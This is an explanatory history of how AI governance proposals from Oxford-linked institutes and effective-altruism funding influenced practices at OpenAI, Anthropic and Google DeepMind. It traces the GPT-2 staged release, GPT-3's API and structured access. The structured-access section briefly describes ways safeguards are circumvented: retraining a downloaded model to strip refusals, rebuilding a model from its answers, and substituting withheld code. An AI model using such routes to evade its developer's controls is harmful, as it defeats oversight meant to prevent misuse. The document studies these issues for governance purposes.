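# How AI Governance Research Ideas Became Policy Positions at Frontier AI Labs

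## Which ideas, researchers and companies are involved?

AI governance is the study of how companies, governments and international bodies should manage artificial intelligence, and the effort to get them to do it well. Between 2018 and 2024, a small group of researchers in this field proposed ways to govern the most capable AI systems. Donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, paid many of their salaries. Versions of most of their proposals later appeared in the practices, promises and requests to governments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are called "frontier labs" because they train the most capable general AI models.

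Oxford researchers probably had some influence on the labs' positions. But the labs also had commercial and political reasons to favor some of these policies, and might have arrived at them without the researchers' help.

### The five ideas

Each idea has a rough date at which somebody first set it out under its present name, though the underlying thought is often older.

- The windfall clause (2020): an AI firm makes a binding promise to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extremely large.
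- Compute governance (2021): governments or companies use control over chips and data centres to monitor, restrict or steer AI development ("compute" is computing power).
- Structured access (2022): a developer lets people use a model through a service that the developer controls, without giving them a copy.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations (2023): testers check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon.
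- Licensing of frontier AI (2023): a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models.

The date for compute governance is the least certain of these. Lennart Heim, later a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was using the term in online essays in 2021, but the long paper most people now cite came out in 2024.

In July 2023, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) discussed three of the ideas together in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, their response to a White House request for advice. They wanted the US government to make frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities and report training runs above a compute threshold. They also wanted sellers of computing power to check the identity of their very large customers, as banks do. They were much more hesitant about licensing, so any lab that asked for it outright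 in 2023 went further than they did. They called licensing promising, but were unsure whether the next generation of models would warrant it and thought their other requirements might be enough.

### The researchers

Much of the early work came out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's future. AI was a side interest at first. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI took up AI governance later still, after people there concluded that a technical method for making AI safe might not be enough, because someone would still have to develop and release AI safely. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after years of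 friction with the Philosophy Faculty that housed it.

GovAI dates its founding to 2018, when Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, formed it from two earlier groups at Yale and Oxford. It developed within FHI and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its researchers study how developers should decide what to release, how governments can respond, and how access to compute affects the outcome. It also runs fellowships for newcomers, many of whom go on to work at other organizations.

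The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which started at Cambridge in 2012, works on threats to human survival, including AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, CSER's founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose donation got it started. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director, and Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes".

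The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that advises policymakers on technology and national security. It opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, whose *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* calls the grant large by the funder's standards. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency and, before that, worked at FHI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is in London, where its staff work from Whitehall and offer the British government what CLTR calls "extra hands" on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biotechnology.

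Unlike the others, ARC Evals had staff who worked on the models themselves. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to find out whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR (2023) listed Anthropic and OpenAI as its partners at the time, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have since joined similar pilots.

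### The funder

People in effective altruism (EA) try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and then act on the answer. They usually prioritize problems that affect many individuals deeply (importance), that few others are funding work on (neglectedness), and that extra money would help solve (tractability). Many EAs who apply these criteria choose to work on malaria or farm animal welfare. Others choose advanced AI, because they think even a modest chance of a global catastrophe outweighs most other problems.

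Open Philanthropy was the largest funder to apply this test to AI. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy turned to AI governance before most others, for reasons Holden Karnofsky explained in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought stakes that large made the cause worth funding even if it never succeeded, and hardly anyone else was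 funding it. The only private donor he knew of on a similar scale was Elon Musk, who was then putting money and time into OpenAI. Tractability had been the main obstacle for years. Karnofsky changed his mind partly because of conversations about open technical problems, and partly because he thought philanthropists are good at supporting a young field for decades before it produces anything.

Coefficient Giving (2025) adds the economic argument that competing firms will spend too little on safety, because a company that makes its AI more capable is rewarded quickly, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on other people. It argues that donors can fill the funding gap.

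Another, less flattering reason for the head start is that the funder already knew the people. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions that GiveWell talked in 2011 with both Tallinn and the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk group. Karnofsky saw the danger in this and listed a possible "echo chamber" among the reservations about the whole plan.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security. This somewhat overstates its role, at least for FHI. By Sandberg's figures, about 60% of FHI's core funding between 2005 and 2016 came from an Oxford school endowed by James Martin, and the rest came from a reinsurance company and private donors. *Superintelligence* had also been published before 2015. Open Philanthropy made its first major grant to FHI in 2017, the year FHI's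 governance programme began, so it is more accurate to say that it made a small field much bigger.

### The companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits everyone. It added a business in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the business is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose in its charter) controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

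Seven people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 to build a company that put more weight on safety. Its main product is the Claude family of models. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in a share sale that CBS News called a record (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and it ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, notes the awkwardness of shareholders now wanting profits from a technology that the company's own leaders describe as a possible threat to humanity.

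Google DeepMind is the oldest of the labs. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research team in 2023. DeepMind's contact with the Oxford researchers goes back almost to its founding. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* was circulating.

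### Three levels of adoption

A lab can "adopt" an idea as company practice, as a published commitment or as a public policy position. Company practice is what the lab does, whether or not it has promised to. A published commitment is what it has said in writing that it will do. A public policy position is what it asks governments to require, allow or forbid.

A lab can adopt a policy in one of these senses without adopting it in the others. In 2020 OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 only through an online service, so customers could use the model but not download it. This was structured access in practice, but OpenAI had not promised to release every later model the same way, nor had it asked for a law requiring competitors to do so. In August 2025 it published two models, under the name gpt-oss, for anyone to download.

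METR says that many AI developers have adopted policies based on an approach it prototyped, in which developers strengthen safeguards as tests show a model to be more capable. But a lab may not follow its written policy, so showing that it ran its tests properly and held back any model that failed them requires different evidence.

### What counts as evidence of influence

Few outsiders saw the labs make these decisions, so any case for influence has to rest on indirect evidence. The simplest evidence is the order of events. If a lab was already doing something before researchers proposed it, the proposal did not cause it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a service two years before anyone wrote about "structured access", so the paper that introduced the term cannot explain that choice. A lab acting after a paper appears is much weaker evidence of influence, because the lab may never have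 read the paper, or the lab and the researchers may both have been reacting to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT. Publication dates are also a little misleading, because drafts circulate. In July 2023 Schuett and colleagues were already citing the long paper on computing power, which came out the following February, so a lab that acted between those dates could still have got the idea from the draft.

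Shared wording is stronger evidence that a lab's policy drew on a paper when the wording is unusual. Schuett and colleagues define frontier models partly by "dangerous capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm to public safety and global security". If that whole phrase appeared in a lab's policy, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. "Dangerous capabilities" alone would be weak evidence, since the term is now common in the field. Even an exact match wouldn't show who wrote the phrase first, because a lab employee may have helped draft the paper. It would also be weak evidence of what the lab does, since copying a sentence is easy.

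A paper co-written by lab employees shows that those employees knew of an idea by a certain date and were willing to put their names to it, but not that their employer agreed. Schuett and colleagues include the usual disclaimer that their views are not GovAI's, even though GovAI is a small research nonprofit with far less at stake than a lab. A list of authors also doesn't show who persuaded whom.

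Job moves are similarly ambiguous. GovAI lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the places its alumni have gone, and each move brings someone who holds the ideas into a lab. But labs tend to hire people whose views already suit them, so the hire may be a result of the lab's position. The evidence is stronger if the new hire took charge of the relevant policy and it then changed.

Funding shows who could afford to spend years on a question, but it is a poor guide to what they concluded. Open Philanthropy is the best example. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that stage. Three years later Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation among the risks of its grant to CSET. By 2023 researchers in the field it had helped to build were writing about licences. The funder may have changed its mind, or its grantees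 may not have been taking instructions from it, and a list of grants does not show which. Non-financial support from the companies matters too. METR takes no funding from them but makes heavy use of free access to their models.

The people involved are often the only source on what happened in meetings, but they would also like some credit. Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is neither unbiased nor complete. For example, he writes that GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucracy. That may well be true, but he leaves out a more immediate reason, which involved a frontier lab. Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both posts.

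## What do the jointly written papers show?

Lab employees and governance researchers co-wrote at least five long papers between 2018 and 2024, so the two groups were clearly in contact from early on. The papers' author lists are more reliable evidence than people's memories, which are patchy and sometimes self-serving about how the labs arrived at their policies. Who persuaded whom is much harder to tell from the papers, partly because several authors moved from one group to the other during that period.

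### Who wrote them

The first paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018), looked at how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) examined how outsiders could check what AI developers say about themselves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argued for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued for government rules on the most capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explained how governments could use control over chips to steer AI.

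| Paper | Authors | At a frontier lab | At a governance or safety institute | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | 26 | 3 (OpenAI) | 11 | Miles Brundage (FHI), Shahar Avin (CSER) |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59 | 10 (OpenAI) | 12 | Brundage and Gretchen Krueger (OpenAI), Avin and Haydn Belfield (CSER), Jasmine Wang (Mila, an AI institute in Montreal) |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 21 | 13 (10 Google DeepMind, 2 OpenAI, 1 Anthropic) | 5 | Toby Shevlane (Google DeepMind) |
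| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 6 (4 OpenAI, 2 Google DeepMind) | 6 | Markus Anderljung (GovAI), with Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe (OpenAI) |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | 19 | 5 (OpenAI) | 5 | Girish Sastry (OpenAI), Lennart Heim (GovAI), Belfield (Cambridge) |

The fourth column covers FHI, GovAI, CSER, CSET, CLTR and the Alignment Research Center. It is only a rough guide to who had money from effective altruists, because title pages list employers, not funders. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had funded several of these institutes, but some authors there will have had salaries from elsewhere. The 2020 report had five more authors at Google, including one in Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind.

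About one in nine authors on the 2018 report worked at a lab, compared with a clear majority on the 2023 evaluation paper. Hiring explains some of this increase. Brundage led the 2018 report while at FHI and the 2020 report while at OpenAI, both times with Avin as a co-lead. OpenAI first appears among the leaders' employers in 2020, partly because it had hired Brundage.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

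The 2018 report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which FHI, CSER and a sister institute at Cambridge held in Oxford in February 2017. Brundage and colleagues list 36 participants, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI (Amodei now runs Anthropic), three people from DeepMind, Tallinn, and Helen Toner, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups worked through possible attacks and then defences. Some participants came back the next day and voted on which defences seemed useful and practical.

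Brundage and Avin then led the drafting and sent the draft to everyone who had attended the workshop and to some experts who had not. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, paid for part of the work. The 26 names are in order of contribution, with Clark third and Amodei last. None of the three DeepMind people signed. The workshop was held under Chatham House rules, which barred participants from revealing who had said what, so outsiders cannot tell which suggestions came from people at the labs.

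The authors considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Much of their argument is about the labor that attacks require. Writing a convincing personal email to trick a particular person takes skilled research, so fraudsters must choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones. If software can do the research, more people can attack, they can attack more often, and more victims become worth targeting. AI also makes some new attacks possible, such as imitating a person's voice or steering a swarm of drones. AI systems can themselves be attacked. For example, changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign may be enough to make a self-driving car misread it.

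Short stories illustrate the danger. In one, an AI system works out from the online profile of Jackie, who manages a security robot, that she would find a model train advert hard to resist. She fills in a form for the brochure, which carries malware that steals her password to the robot. In another, a criminal gang uses AI to find flaws in software and spreads a program called WannaLaugh to hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people have to pay 300 euros each to get their data back.

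The third story is written as a police report. A cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots in from the underground car park and sweeps the corridors with them until it recognizes the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. In the last story, the villain is a government. Avinash, who is angry about corruption, writes rants online and orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes to his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat.

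After this, the four main recommendations are rather tame:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should not get in the way of research unless the benefits justify it.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that their work can serve good and bad ends, let this affect what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
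4. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

The first two address a worry raised at the workshop that officials who do not understand AI may write bad rules, and that researchers who could inform them may keep quiet because they fear for their reputations and funding. It is hard to imagine a lab objecting to any of the four, so we learn little from the three OpenAI signatures under them.

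Brundage and colleagues were bolder about openness, though they framed nearly everything as a question for further research. AI researchers at the time usually published their methods and often their code, but Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should be published late or not at all. In a "pre-publication risk assessment", a research group would consider what could go wrong if anyone could use its new result, then decide how much to release. A vague description helps only experts, while a finished model with code and a tutorial helps almost anyone. Holding back more raises the skill a criminal needs, but it also slows honest research. Their example of something that might be too risky to publish in full was software that imitates a particular person's voice.

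Their other main suggestion was "central access licensing", in which a provider keeps the AI system on its own computers and customers use it remotely, under conditions. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses the system, which might make mass phishing uneconomic, and can take legal action against people who break the terms. The paper also describes several weaknesses. A user may be able to reconstruct a model by sending it enough questions. Well-meaning researchers cannot study how the model works. The provider may also become too powerful, which some people at the workshop thought was the biggest danger from AI.

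This is structured access, four years before anyone used the term. The researchers wrote that companies were increasingly offering image recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges the mood of a text) in this way, and asked whether the same arrangement could be good for security. The idea seems to have come from industry, and the researchers added a security reason for something that already made commercial sense. They also warned companies not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition.

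Two more of the five ideas have forerunners in the report. The authors wanted developers to use red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is related to dangerous-capability evaluation but differs from it because the aim was mostly to find security flaws. They also asked whether someone could track the world's computing hardware, roughly as inspectors track nuclear material. Clark, Amodei and their OpenAI colleague Michael Page must have known of all this by February 2018.

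### The 2020 report on checking what developers say

By 2020 more than 80 organizations had published principles for the ethical use of AI, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the organizations followed them. Brundage and colleagues tried to fix this in their second report. It too began with a workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019 with 35 participants from universities, labs and civil society. The organizers acknowledged gaps in who attended, including that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that people of color were underrepresented.

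"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compares AI with air travel. Passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around aviation rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. AI had little of this, so the paper calls on developers to make "verifiable claims", which are precise enough to be false and open to evidence either way. A company's statement that it cares about safety does not meet this standard. The paper's ten recommendations include red teams, rewards for members of the public who find bias or safety problems, and better tools for understanding how AI systems work.

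The proposal on audits addresses a problem with secrecy. Developers have good reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor could see the private material under secure conditions and then report whether the developer's claims were true. The authors thought the auditor could be a government body or a private one, and did not settle who should pay. They discussed licences for auditors, but none of the ten recommendations would require a developer to be audited. Instead, they recommended a task force to study the options.

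A company that reports a failure of its own AI embarrasses itself and helps its competitors avoid the same mistake. The paper suggested that companies report incidents anonymously to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Others could then learn about the cases through a shared database. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, had already built a pilot version of the database from publicly known cases.

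They asked for at least one lab to work out in great detail how much computing power it had used on a single project. If such figures became normal, an auditor might notice that a company had far more computing power than its declared projects needed, and ask what the rest was for. They also wanted governments to pay for computing power at universities, so that academics could test the companies' claims. They did not want to oblige every developer to report everything, but three years later Schuett and colleagues asked the US government to make developers report their large training runs.

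The windfall clause appears only in a footnote.

Most of the ten recommendations are to try something out voluntarily, and a lab could easily have agreed to all of them. Perhaps the OpenAI employees who helped lead the work kept the demands modest. Another, more innocent explanation is that nobody yet knew how to audit an AI system, as the authors themselves said.

### The 2023 paper on regulation

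Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models, with reporting duties and possibly licences. Signing this was a bigger step than signing a call for a task force, so it is worth going through the 24 names. Several people had more than one employer, and each appears here only once:

- OpenAI: 4 (Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who was also a professor at Toronto)
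- Google DeepMind: 2 (Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho)
- Other AI companies: 2 (Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere)
- GovAI: 4 (Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager)
- CSER and CLTR: 2 (Shahar Avin and Jess Whittlestone)
- The law firm Akin Gump: 2
- Universities, think tanks and other nonprofits: 8

One of the eight, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on the paper as an independent contractor for OpenAI. If he counts, labs were paying seven of the authors. None of the authors was from Anthropic, although they thank Clark, who had moved there by then. They also thank Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

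The labs contributed more than the head count suggests. Six people had a leading role, and three of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The title-page notes credit only three of the six, Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, with writing and research, and two of those three were at OpenAI.

The title page also has a disclaimer that being listed as an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", either by the author or by their employer. This could be boilerplate, but Anderljung's account suggests that the authors had real differences. Soon after the paper came out, a critic complained online that its proposals were unambitious. Anderljung replied that governments would probably need stronger versions of them, including something like licensing, though he was unsure about a good deal. He said the main aim had been to get a fairly broad coalition to make the case for regulating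 frontier models. Having many co-authors often leads to weaker recommendations, but he thought the coalition was worth it. Justin Bullock, another author, agreed that it had been hard to find common ground.

So the paper contains roughly what 24 people could accept, and at least one of them wanted it to go further. Neither Anderljung nor Bullock said who held it back. It could just as well have been the lawyers or the academics as the lab employees.

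Anderljung also wanted a coalition because he thought companies calling loudly for regulation could do the cause more harm than good, since people may suspect them of ulterior motives. The same call is more believable when GovAI and a range of academics join in. That helps a researcher who thinks regulation is necessary, but it would help a company just as much if it wanted rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The paper would look the same whichever motive was behind it.

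OpenAI posted the paper by Anderljung and colleagues on its website on July 6, 2023, with the disclaimer included. Companies do not usually host policy proposals they don't want people to read, so OpenAI was probably comfortable with the paper's general direction. Hosting it does not show whether OpenAI would have supported any particular law.

### Who influenced whom?

The papers at least gave researchers and lab employees a common vocabulary. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety and global security". In the same month, Schuett and colleagues used almost the same words in their advice to the White House. Anderljung and Schuett worked on both documents, which explains the match. But Leung and O'Keefe were also among the main writers of the regulation paper, and either of them may have come up with the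 phrase at OpenAI.

Citations are a somewhat better guide because they refer to earlier work. Shevlane and colleagues cite the 2020 report when they recommend that developers report worrying test results to one another and to regulators, so that idea can be traced to an earlier source. The source is not always one of the institutes, though. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with one of the first discussions of computing power in AI governance, in 2018. Hwang attended the Oxford workshop in 2017 as a Google employee.

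The bigger difficulty is that the researchers and the lab employees were partly the same people. Of the five papers' 109 authors, 26 signed at least two, ten signed three or more, and Avin signed all five. Six of those ten (Brundage, Clark, Dafoe, Hadfield, Leung and O'Keefe) worked at a lab when they signed at least one of the papers. Four people, Brundage, Dafoe, Leung and Sebastian Farquhar, were at FHI for one paper and at OpenAI or Google DeepMind for a later one. Paul Christiano went the other way, from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, which he founded in 2021. Dafoe therefore counts as an outside researcher in 2020 and as a lab employee in 2023, though his views were presumably much the same.

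This makes it hard to see the evaluation paper as outsiders persuading a lab. More than half of its authors worked at labs, and Leung, by then at OpenAI, had helped organize a workshop on the subject that February. ARC Evals had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the paper came out. It seems more likely that people who had worked on these questions at Oxford continued to do so at the companies, with better access to the models. That would still be influence of a kind, but it would have come more from the hiring than from the paper.

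None of the five papers commits the companies to anything, and the disclaimers grew broader as the subject came closer to law. In 2018 the authors noted that they still disagreed about many things. In 2020 the authors explained that only the five leaders necessarily stood behind the whole report. The regulation paper and the computing paper both add that no author's employer has endorsed them. Sastry and colleagues describe twelve possible policies, then say that they disagree significantly over which, if any, would be desirable. Five OpenAI employees signed that paper, but their signatures are not good evidence that even those five wanted governments to adopt its policies.

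## How did controlled access to models become normal release practice?

In 2015, OpenAI founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone", because they thought many people with AI could keep the occasional bad actor in check. Five years later, OpenAI kept its best model on its own computers and chose who could use it, and by 2023 most leading developers were doing something similar. Toby Shevlane traced much of this change in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, through 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. He also gave the practice its present name, "structured access", about two years after OpenAI started doing it.

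### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). It was trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. When given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote the rest of the news story, including a made-up Bolivian biologist.

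OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full model, the data and the training code, which AI researchers usually released. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other groups could build something similar, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

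In May, OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" and began presenting this as the first of several stages. It would publish larger and larger versions and watch for misuse after each one. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5 (date from Synced, 2019). Meanwhile, it gave the larger versions to a few outside research groups to study.

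With the full model, OpenAI published what it and these partners had found:

- Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. The last step up in size added little, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who study terrorism, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. They tried it with white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material.
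- OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have helped. OpenAI might also have missed some misuse, as it admitted, since people who had downloaded a version could run it in private.

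The delay only partly worked. Replicating GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in computing power, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done it. Some cooperated by withholding their models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model that specialized in fake news, until September. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI kept malicious people from downloading a comparable model for an extra four to seven months.

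Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to advertise its work. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding such models, because researchers who could not study them would have no defence ready when somebody hostile built one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded OpenAI's intention in an interview with MIT Technology Review but wondered whether so much publicity had been necessary.

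### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane gave the pseudonym "Cameron", told him that staff had played with GPT-2 during 2018 and were unsure whether they had invented deepfakes for text. Some people told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, Cameron generated fake stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was alarmed at how good they had become, as were colleagues who saw them.

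They had other motives. Cameron called the decision partly symbolic, arguing that if AI researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it might matter a great deal. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. There was also some rivalry with Google. In January 2019 a Google team mentioned that its new system might one day write long, realistic articles, and Cameron and others at OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

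Governance researchers had some part in making controlled access normal. Three of the GPT-2 announcement's seven authors (Clark, Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei) had signed the 2018 report on malicious use, which asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some results. Allan Dafoe of GovAI commented on a draft of the announcement. Shevlane credits the 2018 report with making the idea of malicious use more concrete, although the earliest use of the phrase he could find was by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow in 2016. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that it was easy to talk about publication norms and harder to do something about them, which makes GPT-2 sound like a chance to act on the report.

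But Shevlane also found that some people at OpenAI were already thinking about the risks of open publishing when the report came out. Clark and Amodei helped write the report, so it may have recorded their opinions as much as it formed them. The safest conclusion is that people from both places developed the idea together, and those at OpenAI then had a model to try it on.

Shevlane was not a neutral observer, since he worked at GovAI while writing the thesis and joined DeepMind in April 2022, before he had finished revising it. He also had limited access to OpenAI's internal decisions, and much of his account of them comes from Cameron and one colleague. Still, if they had wanted to look good, they would probably have left out the part about beating Google to it.

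### GPT-3 becomes a service

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and in June began offering it through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers, which returned a continuation generated by GPT-3.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its model as a service instead of releasing it for download. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organizations could afford to run such a large model themselves, so a service would let smaller businesses use it. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, because it could cut off a customer but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

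OpenAI reviewed each application before the developer could launch it, asking who would use it, how open-ended it was and what could go wrong. OpenAI generally allowed extracting keywords from a document, did not allow spam or targeted political messaging, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

Shevlane's interviewees remembered selling access to the API as something of an afterthought. According to Cameron, the API began in about January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who learned more about their models when more colleagues could try them, and who then noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, which Cameron said gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money". "Robin", who worked on OpenAI's policy team, saw the API as a way to deal with issues left unresolved from GPT-2. Shevlane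 does not try to settle which motive came first, but he allows that the API may have been mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

The service gave OpenAI much more control than staged release had, partly because GPT-3 was hard to copy. One estimate put the computing cost of a single training run at about $5 million. Leahy again tried to copy OpenAI's model, this time with a group called EleutherAI, but struggled to get enough chips. By February 2022 the group had published a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat", and another interviewee said that leverage in the field comes from "being attached to a big computer."

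Other companies soon copied the arrangement. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel sold access to similar models, with usage rules very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's charter. The drafters had evidently read OpenAI's documents closely and may have pasted from them. This suggests that the practice spread at least partly from one company to another, with little help from Oxford.

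### What Shevlane added

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane presented GPT-3 as an early example of a wider method. His definition of structured access requires the developer to prevent harmful use and to stop people from bypassing its safeguards by changing or rebuilding the system.

Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the model's file, but they can also use the model to write an essay without ever seeing the file. Earlier debates about publication had mostly been about which information to share. He thought this was the wrong question for technology with both good and bad uses, because people would have either too little information to use the system at all or enough to use it however they liked.

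Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code, which turned the model's output into text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot didn't work for users who couldn't find substitute code online, while those who found it could still get the offensive replies. Developers also can't take back published information that turns out to be harmful, or stop the people who have it from passing it on.

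The alternative is to control the tool, which requires two kinds of limits. One kind, "use controls", governs who can use the system and for what. The developer can build these controls into the software, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests, or into its procedures, for example by checking who a customer is. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can turn away customers who want to diagnose patients, without having to remove all the medicine from the training data.

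Use controls are not enough, because anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it to remove the safeguards. So the developer also needs "modification and reproduction controls". It has to keep the model and the training code secret, protect them from theft, and limit how many questions each customer can ask, because someone could otherwise train an imitation on the answers.

Both are much easier when the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor what people do, change the rules, give different users different levels of access, and withdraw an ability that proves dangerous. Shevlane also considered models that run on the user's own machine. A self-driving car, for example, may need its own copy because it cannot count on an internet connection. Researchers had found ways to encrypt such models or make them hard to retrain, but he thought protecting them would always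 be difficult.

By this definition, the GPT-2 release was not structured access. OpenAI's smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. Shevlane calls the release "selective disclosure".

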